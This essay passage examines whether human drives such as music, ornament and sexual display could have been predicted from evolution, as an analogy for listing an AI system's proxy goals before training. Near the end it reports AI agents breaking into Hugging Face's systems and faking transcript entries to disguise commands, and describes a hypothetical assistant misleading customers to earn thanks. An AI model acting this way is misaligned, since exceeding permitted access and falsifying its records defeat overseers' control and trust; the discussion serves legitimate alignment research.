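Ancestry would also have misled her about the form the drive took. Von Rueden and Jaeggi think that prestige matters far more in humans than in other primates, because people depend on one another to get food and raise children. Humans also often band together against individuals who bully them. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews growing evidence that dominance still matters and works separately from prestige. But if she had known only about apes, she would probably have expected men to rise mainly by fighting, and rank to make a much larger difference to how many children they had. To predict a wish for freely given respect, she would have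 needed to know that humans learn their skills from one another.

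## Ornament, art and music

Undiscovered chemistry could excuse an observer for failing to predict the pill, but not for failing to predict art and music. People in the ancestral environment already used their voices, hands and coloured earth to sing, paint and decorate themselves. If her list omits these activities, she either left out a drive or failed to see what the listed drives would lead people to do.

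### The oldest art

The oldest securely dated rock art is a hand stencil in a cave on Muna, an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia. Hunt (2026), in *Discovered*, reports that someone sprayed red pigment around a hand held against the wall at least 67,800 years ago, and that someone later narrowed the fingers until they looked like claws. The age comes from a mineral crust that grew over the pigment, so the stencil could be much older. The archaeologist Paul Pettitt warned against assuming that *Homo sapiens* made it, since other humans, such as the Denisovans, probably lived in the region.

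Whether older marks count as art depends on the definition. Live Science's *World's oldest known rock art predates modern humans' entrance into Europe* mentions a hashtag-like pattern drawn on a South African stone 73,000 years ago, and zigzags on an Indonesian shell from 540,000 years ago, possibly carved by *Homo erectus*. Maxime Aubert, the Sulawesi study's senior author, doubts that the South African lines were meant as an image. Ornaments are less disputed. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* cites shell jewellery that humans made at least 70,000 years ago, and shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are about twice as old.

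An observer could have explained ornament with drives she had already listed. Beads can show wealth, skill or membership of a group, all of which matter to people who want respect. Aubert thinks the Sulawesi stencils may also have marked who belonged to a group. Music is harder to explain this way. The oldest known flutes, from caves in southern Germany, are about 40,000 years old, but singing leaves no trace, so the best evidence comes from more recent societies.

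### Songs from 315 societies

Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and diversity in human song*, searched a database of ethnographies covering 315 societies. They found descriptions of music in 309, and other documents showed that the remaining six had music too. They then collected 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies, chosen to be largely independent of one another. Songs varied in how formal, lively and religious they were, and this variation was about six times as great within a typical society as between societies.

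To find out what people sing about and when, the team compared passages about song with random passages from the same documents. They identified each passage's subject by the database's topic tags and, separately, by keywords. They tested 20 activities that scholars had linked to song. Both methods supported the link for 14, and only one did for the other six. The table shows five of the activities.

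| Activity | Tagged passages about song | Number expected by chance | Keyword matches in passages about song | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 1,499 | 431 | 11,145 | 3,283 |
| Healing | 1,651 | 1,063 | 3,983 | 2,466 |
| Infant care | 63 | 44 | 688 | 561 |
| Love | 158 | 140 | 1,625 | 804 |
| Group bonding | 141 | 163 | 1,582 | 1,424 |

The tag results for love and group bonding could easily be due to chance, but the tag for love was a poor match because it covered arranging a marriage.

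The team also played recordings from 86 societies to 29,357 website visitors and asked whether each song was a dance song, a lullaby, a healing song or a love song. The visitors were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did best with dance songs (54.4%) and hardly better than chance with love songs (26.2%).

One society has since proved a partial exception to this pattern. The anthropologist Kim Hill spent more than 120 months among the Northern Aché of Paraguay between 1977 and 2020. According to UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren't universal human behaviors*, neither he nor any other researcher saw them dance or sing to a baby. Adults sang alone, the men mainly about hunting and the women about dead relatives. The Aché probably once had dances and lullabies and lost them when their numbers fell sharply, just as they lost the ability to make fire.

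The fact that all or nearly all societies share a practice is weak evidence that humans have a specific drive for it. Almost every society makes fire, but nobody thinks humans have a drive to rub sticks together, because people who need warmth and cooked food will keep using the technique once they learn it. Manvir Singh, who worked on both studies, says the Aché case doesn't refute the idea that humans evolved to dance or to respond to lullabies, but he now thinks teaching matters much more than he had supposed.

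The word "music" also causes difficulties. *Musicality in human vocal communication* gives the example of the Igbo word *nkwa*, which covers singing, playing instruments and dancing. An observer who had predicted "music" might have meant something narrower than what people do.

### Is music cheesecake for the ears?

The psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake" in *How the Mind Works* (1997). People like cheesecake because it is rich in fat and sugar, and they have no separate drive for it. Pinker thinks music stimulates abilities that humans evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, picking out one sound from many and responding to cries. On this view, an observer who knew about those abilities could have predicted that people would find ways to stimulate them for pleasure, but could hardly have predicted specific musical forms such as the fugue.

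Two notes sound consonant, or smooth together, when their frequencies form a simple ratio, such as 2:1 or 3:2. The overtones of a human voice have the same ratios. If musical pleasure came directly from hearing that evolved to follow voices, people everywhere should prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones. Josh McDermott and colleagues tested this in 2016 with the Tsimane of Bolivia, who could hear the difference but found both kinds of chord equally pleasant. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* takes such differences between societies as a sign that culture may shape musical taste.

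A few people with normal hearing enjoy food and money but get no pleasure from music. This doesn't refute Pinker's "cheesecake hypothesis" that music is a by-product, since a by-product, like an adaptation, can depend on one particular connection in the brain. Edward Hagen, an anthropologist who favours a rival theory, says in Washington State University's *War songs and lullabies behind origins of music* that he can't completely dismiss the hypothesis, although he thinks it explains the evidence as a whole poorly.

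### Songs for lovers

Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that music first evolved to charm the opposite sex. Geoffrey Miller developed the idea in *The Mating Mind* (2000), arguing that art and music show off a capable brain. An observer who knew that humans choose their partners carefully, and that a partner's intelligence is hard to judge directly, could have expected courtship to include difficult performances.

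However, listeners in the 2019 study found love songs the hardest to recognize, whereas one would expect them to stand out if courtship were the main reason for music. One would also expect males to do most of the singing, as they do in seals, baleen whales and some songbirds. But Savage, Loui and colleagues point out in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* (2021) that the ability to learn songs is not biased toward males in humans, parrots or elephants.

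In a 2014 experiment by Benjamin Charlton, women near their fertile days preferred the composers of more complex melodies as short-term partners, which gives some support to the idea that music helped in courtship. But Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Swedish twins in 2015 and found that musical people were generally no more successful sexually than others, although men with greater musical achievements did have more children. Sexual success and number of children are closer to what selection acts on than the stated preferences Charlton measured. Both studies looked at people in modern societies, so neither can rule out that music helped in courtship long ago.

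### Songs for the group

Primates build friendships by grooming, which usually involves one partner at a time. Many people can sing or dance together, so music might have allowed larger groups to stay friendly. Ellen Dissanayake, who writes about the origins of art, traces music to the exaggerated sounds and movements that mothers and babies exchange, which communities later elaborated into ceremonies. Savage and colleagues think bonding, which includes courtship and infant care, unites most of the other explanations. They suggest that people first invented something like music, and that selection then favoured those who were good at it, much as it favoured adults who could digest milk once people began dairying.

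If they are right, an observer would have needed to notice that human groups were growing too large for grooming. Pinker objects that this wouldn't have been enough. Even if dancing bonds people, he asks, "why would anyone have predicted, a priori" that it would? Savage and colleagues answer that a steady beat and repeated patterns let people predict one another's actions and keep in time, that brains find correct predictions rewarding, and that people come to like those they share the reward with. An observer who knew this much about brains could have seen that a beat would help a group act together, but it is less clear that she would have expected keeping time to make people fond of each other.

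The theory predicts that people should sing in groups more often than alone. *Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context* reports this pattern in two large collections, where 67% and 65% of entries involved group singing, though public performances may also be easier for a visiting researcher to record than somebody humming at home. But the Aché, who lived in bands and depended on one another, sang alone. The theory also predicts that solitary reptiles and schooling fish should lack anything like music. That prediction could prove false, but Savage and colleagues add that a species living in larger groups than its musical abilities would suggest must have some other way to coordinate, such as the suppression of breeding in naked mole-rats. This addition makes the theory harder to disprove, a practice Gould and Lewontin criticized.

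### Songs that are hard to fake

Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, reject all three of these explanations as incomplete or wrong. They argue that music evolved to give listeners information they could trust. Any group can claim to be united, but only people who have spent time practising together can perform a complicated dance in step, so a good performance shows strangers that the group is a strong alliance. Babies need to know whether an adult is paying attention to them, and singing is good evidence because an adult can't sing to a baby and talk to somebody else at the same time. The baby can also hear where the adult is.

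Here the observer would have needed to look for situations in which one party has a reason to deceive another, such as between parents and babies. A baby benefits from more attention than is best for a parent with other children to raise, so the parent may pretend to be paying more attention than they are.

In 2017, Mehr and colleagues derived a prediction from this about Prader-Willi syndrome, in which certain genes that are normally active only in the copy inherited from the father don't work. Biologists think genes from the father favour greater demands on the mother, since her later children may not be his. Babies with the syndrome are undemanding and feed weakly. If song satisfies a demand for attention, people with the syndrome might need less of it to be soothed. The team compared 39 people with the syndrome and 589 without it, and music slowed the heart rate more in those with the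 syndrome. This is the closest parallel in the study of music to Alexander's mole-rat prediction, although the sample of people with the syndrome was small and the team had not predicted every difference it measured.

Evidence from a field test is weaker. In *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts*, Chittar and colleagues followed BaYaka women in central Africa on trips to find food and found that they were more likely to sing when carrying a baby. The study included only five women, according to *The adaptive role of musicality in human evolution*. The bonding theory would also predict the same result.

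The Aché are a problem for the signalling explanation as well as the bonding one. Aché parents calm babies with playful speech, smiles and funny faces. A parent making faces at a baby is also plainly paying attention to it, so the observer could not have predicted from the need for a trustworthy signal that the signal would be a song.

### Practice for the mind

Tooby and Cosmides proposed another explanation in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?* (2001). A human brain is far from finished at birth, and many of its abilities develop only through use. Practice brings no immediate benefit, so selection had to make it enjoyable in itself, at least when nothing more urgent was happening. Play-fighting kittens are practising too. Tooby and Cosmides think stories are especially useful because a listener can learn from dangers and betrayals without suffering them.

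An observer could have reasoned that young mammals play, and that species with long childhoods and much to learn play more, so humans should play a great deal and perhaps never stop entirely. Of the five explanations, this one requires the least special knowledge, but it is vague about what people will play at.

If music is practice, it might improve other skills. In 2020, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 54 studies of music lessons, covering almost 7,000 children. After allowing for study quality, they found no benefit for thinking skills or schoolwork. The evidence for fiction is also weak. A 2013 experiment seemed to show that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, but a larger attempt to repeat it, with 792 people, found no effect. Tooby and Cosmides could reply that ordinary play and conversation already provide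 enough practice, so a term of violin lessons adds nothing. That may be true, but it would be hard to test.

### Several explanations and one chimpanzee

More than one of these theories may be right, though their supporters often assume that only one can be. Savage and colleagues compare choosing between them to asking whether vision is for spotting predators or for finding food. Mehr and colleagues themselves concluded in 2019 that music has no "single prototypical adaptive function". Bowling, Hoeschele and Dunn (2021), in *Progress without exclusion in the search for an evolutionary basis of music*, think signalling is a strong contender but see no good reason to exclude its rivals. *Three evolutionary functions of human music* adds defence against predators, getting food and preparing for war to the proposed functions.

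Having more explanations for music does not make it easier to predict. Chimpanzees also court, make friends, care for infants, confront rival groups and play, but they do not sing. Among other primates, only gibbons, titi monkeys, tarsiers and the indri, a large lemur, are usually said to sing. An observer who predicted song wherever she found these needs would have been wrong many times.

The observer would have done better if she had known that humans would learn to speak. Humans are the only primates that can learn complicated new sounds. Savage and colleagues say that this ability has evolved independently at least seven times, and many of the animals that have it, including songbirds, parrots and whales, produce what we call song. A fairly good rule is that animals that copy sounds and live in groups will sing. But to use this rule, she would first have had to predict speech, which is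 at least as hard to predict as music.

### How a peacock's tail can run away

In each of these explanations, something in the environment or in human life makes music useful. The theory of sexual selection includes a case where the environment doesn't settle the outcome. Its standard example is the peacock, whose long train makes flying harder and is easy for a tiger to see. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the sight of a peacock's feather made him sick. He later argued that the train exists because peahens prefer males that have it, but he did not explain that preference.

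The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher offered an explanation, most fully in 1930. If some peahens prefer slightly longer trains, their sons tend to inherit the father's long train and their daughters the mother's preference. Genes for long trains and genes for preferring them therefore end up in the same families. When long-trained sons attract more mates, they also spread their mothers' preference, which makes long trains still more attractive. This process doesn't require long trains to be useful for anything except attracting mates.

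Russell Lande turned this into mathematics in *Models of Speciation by Sexual Selection on Polygenic Traits* (1981). A simplified version needs two numbers for each flock. *L* is the average train length in centimetres, and *p* is the strength of the peahens' preference, measured as the percentage by which one extra centimetre increases a male's matings. Suppose that 40 cm is best for survival, and that an extra centimetre costs more the longer the train already is. If each extra centimetre reduces a male's chance of survival by 0.05% for every centimetre beyond 40, the net advantage of a slightly longer train is

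advantage = *p* − 0.05(*L* − 40).

Trains get longer while this is positive and shorter while it is negative. They stop changing when it is zero, which happens whenever

*L* = 40 + 20*p*.

This is the equation of a line. To see whether a flock stays on it, we also need to know how *p* changes. In Lande's model, a peahen has the same number of chicks whomever she chooses, so selection does not act on her preference directly. The preference changes only because its genes travel with those for train length. In each generation,

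change in *L* = ½*G* × advantage,

change in *p* = ½*B* × advantage,

where *G* is the amount of inherited variation in train length and *B* measures how strongly genes for long trains and for preferring them occur together. The half appears because only males are being selected. Both changes contain the same advantage, so when it reaches zero, both stop. Every point on the line is therefore a resting place, and no force moves the flock from one point to another.

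Now suppose two flocks live in identical forests, with the same tigers and food. Both start with trains of 40 cm, but by chance the western flock's founding peahens have a stronger preference. Suppose also that *B* is 0.02 times *G*, so that *p* rises by 0.02 for each centimetre that trains lengthen.

| | Eastern flock | Western flock |
|---|---|---|
| Preference at the start | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Preference at the end | 1.0% | 3.0% |
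| Train length at the end | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Survival at the end, compared with a 40 cm train | 90% | 41% |

An observer who knew everything about the forest could have worked out the line, but not where on it each flock would end up. A flock can also move along the line after reaching it. If chance makes the eastern peahens a little choosier, nothing pushes them back, and trains lengthen to match. If *B* had been more than 0.05 times *G*, neither flock would have reached the line, and trains would have kept growing until something outside the model stopped them. This "runaway" growth gives the process its name.

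Mark Kirkpatrick reached a similar result in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Female Choice* (1982), in a model with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. Suppose ornamented males are 20% less likely to survive, and choosy females are three times as likely to pick an ornamented male as a plain one when they meet both. If fewer than 12.5% of females are choosy, the ornament disappears. If more than 30% are, every male ends up with it. Between those limits, the proportion of males with the ornament settles at a level that depends on the share of choosy females. If 20% of females are choosy, about 43% of males are born with the ornament.

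The crucial assumption, that preferences and ornaments become linked, has some experimental support. In 1994 Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo reported an experiment with stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. They bred from males with short stalks for 13 generations without selecting females for their preferences, and the females of that line came to prefer short-stalked males.

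### What the critics give back to the observer

In the model, being choosy does a peahen no harm. Real peahens spend time comparing males and may meet a tiger while they do it. If choosiness does even slight harm, the preference slowly weakens, and the flock moves along the line until trains are back at 40 cm. The observer could then firmly, but wrongly, predict that peacocks look much like peahens. In 1991, Andrew Pomiankowski and colleagues showed how the preference could persist. Mutations are more likely to spoil an elaborate train than to improve it, so a choosy peahen avoids damaged genes, and this can make up for the harm of choosing. The flock then settles at one point, where the train is longer than is best for survival. To predict that point, the observer would need to know the mutation rate and the harm of choosing, both of which she could in principle measure.

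Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that ornaments are attractive because they handicap their owners. A sick or badly fed peacock can't grow a splendid train or survive with one, so the train shows his condition. The observer could therefore predict that choosy females will pay attention to something that weak males can't produce. If she knew that parasites were common, she could also expect the ornament to be worse in infected males. She still couldn't predict whether the ornament would be a train, a red comb or a loud voice.

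The evidence from peacocks is mixed. At Whipsnade in England, Marion Petrie and colleagues found that peahens preferred males with more eyespots, and the chicks of males with larger eyespots grew faster and survived better. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues then watched a flock in Japan for seven years and found no sign that peahens preferred more elaborate trains. Roslyn Dakin and Robert Montgomerie suggested in 2011 that peahens reject males that have lost many eyespots but don't distinguish among males with normal trains. If so, peahens today can learn little about a healthy male's condition from his train, even if they once could.

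In other cases, the preference may have existed before the ornament. Guppies in Trinidad eat orange fruit that falls into their streams, and both sexes peck at small orange objects. Helen Rodd and colleagues found in 2002 that females liked orange males most in the populations where guppies were most attracted to orange objects. Nancy Burley found that female zebra finches preferred males on whose legs she had put red plastic rings, which worked rather like Tinbergen's striped rod.

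This helps the observer more than Zahavi's theory does, because she can use it to predict the colour. But she would have to study the animal's senses as well as its surroundings, just as she needed to know the shape of the sweet receptor to predict the taste of aspartame. For the peacock, she would need to know why eyespots first interested peahens, which is still unclear.

### From feathers to human taste

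Fisher's process explains human art less well than it explains the peacock's train. In that process, tastes differ between populations because their genes differ. But a child adopted from another continent grows up liking the songs and clothes of the people around her, so most differences in human taste must be learned. Both sexes also sing, paint and wear jewellery, whereas among peafowl only the male has a train.

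The 2019 song study is also evidence against a purely arbitrary origin for music. If a runaway process had produced the taste for song separately in different populations, we would expect some of them to lack it, as many birds lack a train. But all the societies in the study had music, and their songs covered much the same range. A runaway could still have happened once, before humans spread out of Africa, and left all their descendants with the same taste.

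Copying can make any of a range of customs stable without any help from genes. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, largely because other families expected it of a bride. A family that stopped alone risked its daughters' marriage prospects, but if all families stopped, none would be at a disadvantage. In Dingxian, a district south of Beijing, nearly all women born before 1890 had bound feet, and almost none of those born after 1915 did. Other things in China were changing too, but a drive can't have changed within one generation. People still wanted marriageable daughters, but the standard for marriageability had changed. Someone who knew human drives perfectly could have predicted that people would alter their appearance to win mates and respect, but would have needed to know the history of Chinese fashion to predict foot-binding.

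A fair list of predicted drives would therefore have included the wish to look impressive, but it need not have included foot-binding, face paint or any other specific ornament. Music is the best candidate for a drive that the list's writer would have missed, but the evidence doesn't show whether humans have inherited a separate pleasure in music or only the abilities that music uses.

### Poetry, chess, sport and celibacy

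Other activities seem just as hard to explain by survival and reproduction alone. One way to sort them is to ask whether people would still do them if they satisfied none of the drives already listed. If so, the list is missing a drive, unless the pleasure comes from an ability that evolved for something else.

Poetry is probably a by-product. Savage and colleagues place it, with chant, between speech and song. Poetry uses the rhythm and repetition that make songs easy to remember, so people without writing could preserve long stories in verse. Poets also compete for admiration and write to lovers. But people enjoy reciting poems alone, and that pleasure needs the same explanation as humming alone. If humans have a separate drive for music, it may also lead them to poetry.

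Chess is about 1,500 years old, which is far too recent for selection to have made people like it. Winning brings respect, which explains tournaments, but some people spend evenings alone solving chess problems that they never mention to anyone. They seem to enjoy the puzzle itself. An observer who had predicted a drive to play, because young mammals play, could explain chess as a combination of play and status seeking in a form that one culture happened to invent. If she had not predicted that drive, she could learn from chess that she had missed it.

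Sport is easier to predict because its ingredients are older. Young primates wrestle and chase one another, and people admire strength and skill. It is harder to explain why a supporter shouts at the television when he is alone at home, where his loyalty earns him no respect from other fans. A readiness to take sides would explain it, since for most of human history people whose group was fighting another were unlikely to be watching from a safe distance. If so, sport combines known drives, and broadcasting adds a mismatch between those drives and the modern setting.

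Celibacy is the only one of the four that leaves a person with no children, and it doesn't require a drive. A monk may accept it because he wants respect, closeness to God, a secure living or an escape from a marriage he dreads. Often the decision isn't his. In Tibetan villages in western China, parents commonly sent a young son to a monastery. A 2022 study of these villages by Alberto Micheletti and colleagues found that men with a monk for a brother owned more yaks and had more children, probably because fewer brothers competed for the family's animals.

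Hamilton's rule shows why the parents and the boy might disagree. Suppose he would otherwise have had three children. His full brothers' children carry half as many of his gene variants as his own would, so for him the brothers would need to have more than six extra children between them to outweigh the loss. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so for them more than three extra would be enough. With four or five extra, selection would favour parents who sent their son away and sons who would rather have stayed at home.

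## Whether the human case shows that AI proxy goals cannot be listed

A company that is about to train an AI system could try to prevent goal misgeneralization by *enumeration*. Its staff would write down every proxy goal the system might plausibly acquire, and then check for each one. The history of human drives seems to show that this can't work:

1. An AI system's learned goals are related to its training objective (what training rewards) as human drives are related to fitness.
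2. Nobody could have listed the human drives in advance.
3. Developers can foresee a system's goals no better than an observer of the ancestral environment could have foreseen human drives.
4. Therefore, any list of goals that developers write in advance will leave out some that matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong version of this view. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), a review of their book, quotes their claim that the link between what an AI was trained for and what it ends up caring about is "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". It also quotes their claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". If they are right, a list of goals could be complete only by luck.

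### Is training like natural selection?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks AI training should be compared with one person's learning rather than with evolution. Selection acted on genes, which shape the brain's reward circuits and its way of learning. Each person then acquires her wants by learning in her own surroundings, so selection did not act on those wants directly. Training changes an AI system's network directly, much as experience changes a brain. Pope once estimated that human learning deserved about 60% of the weight, and evolution about 4%, in reasoning about how a system's goals will relate to its training. He later moved much of the weight to experiments on AI systems.

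Pope adds that humans evolved only once, in conditions nobody can now observe, whereas researchers can study the billions of people who are learning today. People usually want things similar to those they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to rid the world of them.

The billions of people are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because nearly all of them have the same drives. They show in detail how one set of drives leads to many learned wants, but not what a different set would lead to. Pope's comparison also doesn't make a list of goals easy to write, because it puts developers in the position of Ev, the imaginary designer who chose her humans' drives and still could not have foreseen that some would care about Jupiter. Developers write the reward function, so they don't have to predict it, but they do have to predict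 what a system will come to want as a result.

Pope also argues that selection could not have made humans want fitness, because no ancestor had the concept. The example of grandchildren suggests that this explains only a small part of the human case, but AI does differ from humans in this respect. Language models learn from a large amount of human writing before developers start rewarding them, so they already have some idea of honesty or helpfulness that training can strengthen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, makes this point against Yudkowsky and Soares. Developers therefore have reason to list the intended goal as a serious candidate.

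Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that fitness is not the goal of selection. Selection favours particular traits in particular conditions, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. When soot blackened English cities, birds found dark peppered moths harder to see than light ones, and the dark moths became common. When the air cleared, the light ones took over again. Describing all of this as the pursuit of fitness can hide the fact that selection reversed direction twice. Engineers who train a system to sort pictures, by contrast, keep the same criterion throughout. Sotala thinks humans mostly still want what selection favoured in their ancestors. If so, the human case may even be weak evidence that trained systems will keep the goals their training favoured.

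One commenter replied that drives differ in how closely they fix behaviour. Breathing is hardly separate from the urge to breathe, but curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. For almost all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people eradicated smallpox without acquiring any new drive. Sotala answered that people from the distant past would have understood the motive, even if the method looked like magic. Both may be right, since a list of human drives would not have needed a new entry for the smallpox campaign, but nobody could have predicted the campaign from the list.

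The contrast with AI training is also less sharp than Sotala suggests. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a hypothetical future system whose developers keep adding new tasks and may rewrite the rules it is supposed to follow. What training favours in such a system would change over time, although the developers would at least know when they had changed it.

### The breeder's objection

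Another objection is that developers choose what to reward, as animal breeders do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks breeding is a better comparison than natural selection and leads to a much more tentative conclusion. If someone had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have both traits, at least across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the cleverest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might fail only at abilities far beyond those of humans today.

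In a comment on Hanson's essay, Vasco Grilo quoted a similar argument by the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Dog breeders select ruthlessly against aggression towards people, and owners usually have a dog put down if it attacks someone. AI companies likewise try to eliminate behaviour that alarms their users. This pressure can go too far, as in Boudry's own example of Google's image generator producing ethnically diverse Vikings.

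Duncan Sabien, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but was speaking for himself, replied with the example of a tiger. Tigers are bright orange, but deer and antelope can't easily tell orange from green. Selection favored coats that were hard for prey to see, so the tiger's coat remained conspicuous to us. Training likewise shapes only what developers can check, and it may leave a system odd in ways they can't see. Sabien adds that even breeders, who start from an animal they know well, couldn't produce pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems.

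A critic of the reply pointed out that breeders have far less control than AI developers, who can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples, which makes bizarre hidden rules less likely. Sabien accepts that this tendency exists but doesn't think it is strong enough to solve the problem.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, and after some generations many of them wagged their tails and sought out people. Some also had floppy ears and patchy coats, though a few of these features may have been present in the fur-farm foxes he started with. It would have been easier to predict that the foxes would enjoy human company than that some would have floppy ears, which is some encouraging evidence that an AI's proxy goals can be listed. But Belyaev selected directly for tameness,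 and nobody knows which traits of an AI system would be by-products like the floppy ears.

Natural selection, human learning and breeding are therefore all imperfect models of training. None of them suggests that a system's goals will be either unrelated or identical to what its training rewarded.

### Could anyone have listed the human drives?

In January 2026 the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder challenged the examples in Hanson's summary of the book (ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception). He thinks natural selection made such preferences predictable. He argues that because every creature has limited time and brainpower, any creature that does well must have some way of detecting that it has reached an important subgoal, such as getting energy. The detector will check only a few features, with limited precision, and it will be precise mainly about distinctions that mattered during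 selection. Ancestral people gained from telling ripe fruit from unripe, but not from telling sugar from sucralose, which didn't exist. So something will probably turn up that sets off the detector by resembling the old signal but doesn't provide what the detector was for.

Lieder thinks developers could apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a company trains an assistant to solve customers' problems and rewards it when a customer writes back to say thank you. The subgoal is a solved problem, and the assistant's evidence for it is a grateful message. An assistant that learned to seek grateful messages would do well in training, but might later persuade customers that their problems were solved when they weren't. Someone could write that entry without knowing how the assistant works inside. Lieder suggests that developers can use such entries to prevent the failures, reduce the harm, or keep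 the system away from situations where the failures are likely. He compares this last option to banning addictive drugs.

His method still needs a guess about which features the detector will use. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the book's main arguments, lists four goals that would have produced the same behavior in training for the agent that ran past the coin: reaching the coin, reaching the end of the level, reaching something yellow and reaching something round. The list is good, but it was written after the agent's learned goal was known.

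Erich Grunewald replied that Lieder's method works for simple cases such as sucralose but not for the peacock's tail. He also thought nobody could have predicted human activities such as poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism, sport and philosophy from first principles. He argued that Lieder's reasoning might show that something will go wrong, but not what, and he wasn't sure how much that would help anyone building an AI system.

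Grunewald is right that nobody would have listed chess among human wants. But most of his examples seem to combine broader drives, as chess combines play with the wish for respect. His list is therefore much better evidence that specific wants are unpredictable than that drives are unpredictable.

The peacock is a harder case, because the outcome in the runaway model depends on a feedback loop between the males' trains and the females' taste. A system trained against a fixed test has no such loop. One might arise if developers trained two systems together, with each judging the other's work, since a quirk in one system's judgments could then spread to the other. An observer who knew about this training setup could at least foresee that the outcome would be hard to predict.

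Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, imagines an anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would notice empathy, parental instincts and a taste for revenge, and she might correctly predict that these would last through great cultural changes. She would not conclude that humans are trying to have as many babies as possible.

Belrose chose three tendencies that did last, so the example may benefit from hindsight. The anthropologist might also have predicted that people would keep moving camp with the seasons, and she would have been wrong about most of their descendants. She also had a large advantage over the observer in the earlier examples, because she could watch living humans. Her success is therefore better evidence that we can identify a system's goals by studying it after training than that we can list them beforehand.

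In Yudkowsky and Soares's own story, as *IABIED Book Review* retells it, two aliens discuss what evolution will make humans want. The first expects humans to care only about fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to have children. The second correctly expects them to care about things that went along with fitness, such as tasty food and their loved ones. If an alien could predict this much, the drives were not entirely unpredictable.

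### Does the argument prove too much?

Another objection, from Hanson, is that the argument also applies to our descendants, who will change through selection and culture. If we can infer almost nothing from a mind's origins about what it will want in new conditions, then we can't predict what our descendants will want either. When any future population is divided into a small "us" and a large, changed "them", the same reasoning implies that "they" will want strange things and kill "us" to get those things. Few people believe this about their great-grandchildren, so Hanson concludes that something is wrong with the reasoning.

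Some people told Hanson that AI will change faster than human descendants would. He answers that culture changes fast too, and that he doesn't see why the speed of change should matter by itself. Others said that human desires are less malleable than those of AI systems, but Hanson thinks that culture makes humans quite malleable.

The second reply is stronger than he allows. People can predict that their great-grandchildren will like sugar, because those children will inherit almost the same taste receptors. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that descendants are fairly predictable and still say that AI systems aren't, since no AI system has inherited human drives. But in making this reply, they give up the general claim that knowing a mind's origins is little help in predicting its wants. The reply depends instead on how different AI systems are from us, which researchers can investigate.

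Foot-binding and religious celibacy also support Hanson's point about culture. A person can inherit all the usual drives and still want things her great-grandparents would have found appalling.

### What developers can do that the observer could not

An observer of human evolution sees only one run and can't interfere. The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book, pointed out that AI developers can test a system in many environments, including some designed to bring out bad behaviour. They can correct an individual system in detail, while selection could only choose among whole genomes. They can partly examine what happens inside the network. They can train against a desire for power, while selection favoured creatures that spread.

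Developers can also train a system more than once. Suppose that random differences between training runs cause a certain proxy goal to appear in 20% of them. Ten runs would then have about an 89% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but developers would still need a test that revealed it. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated worlds, repeated runs showed that the reward for movement could evolve in either direction. Few companies could afford to train their largest systems ten times, and smaller versions, which are cheaper to train, may learn different goals.

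Defenders of the book reply that some odd goals won't be visible while testing is still possible. These goals may emerge only after a system has thought for a long time about what it wants, corrected what it sees as its own mistakes, or helped build its successor. One commenter compares the problem to testing how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy. The subject wouldn't believe the offer, and giving him a little power would prove little, because a disloyal general may behave perfectly while he commands a single battalion.

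In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organization METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices to find out why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, which is far more direct evidence than anyone studying human evolution has had.

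But the investigators had only six days on site and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't question the main model involved. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another.

The investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. METR had already called for inquiries into, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Being able to trace it would be the developers' greatest advantage over someone studying evolution, who can't change the ancestral environment to see which drives disappear.

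Developers are therefore better placed than the observer to predict at least some goals, but they may have no advantage in predicting goals that appear only when a system has far more power or independence than its testers can give it.

### A list published in advance

At least one group has published a list of possible AI goals before the systems in question existed. The list, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and his colleagues published in April 2025. It covers the possible goals of "Agent-3", an imagined system that can do the work of a skilled AI engineer. Kokotajlo and two co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour.

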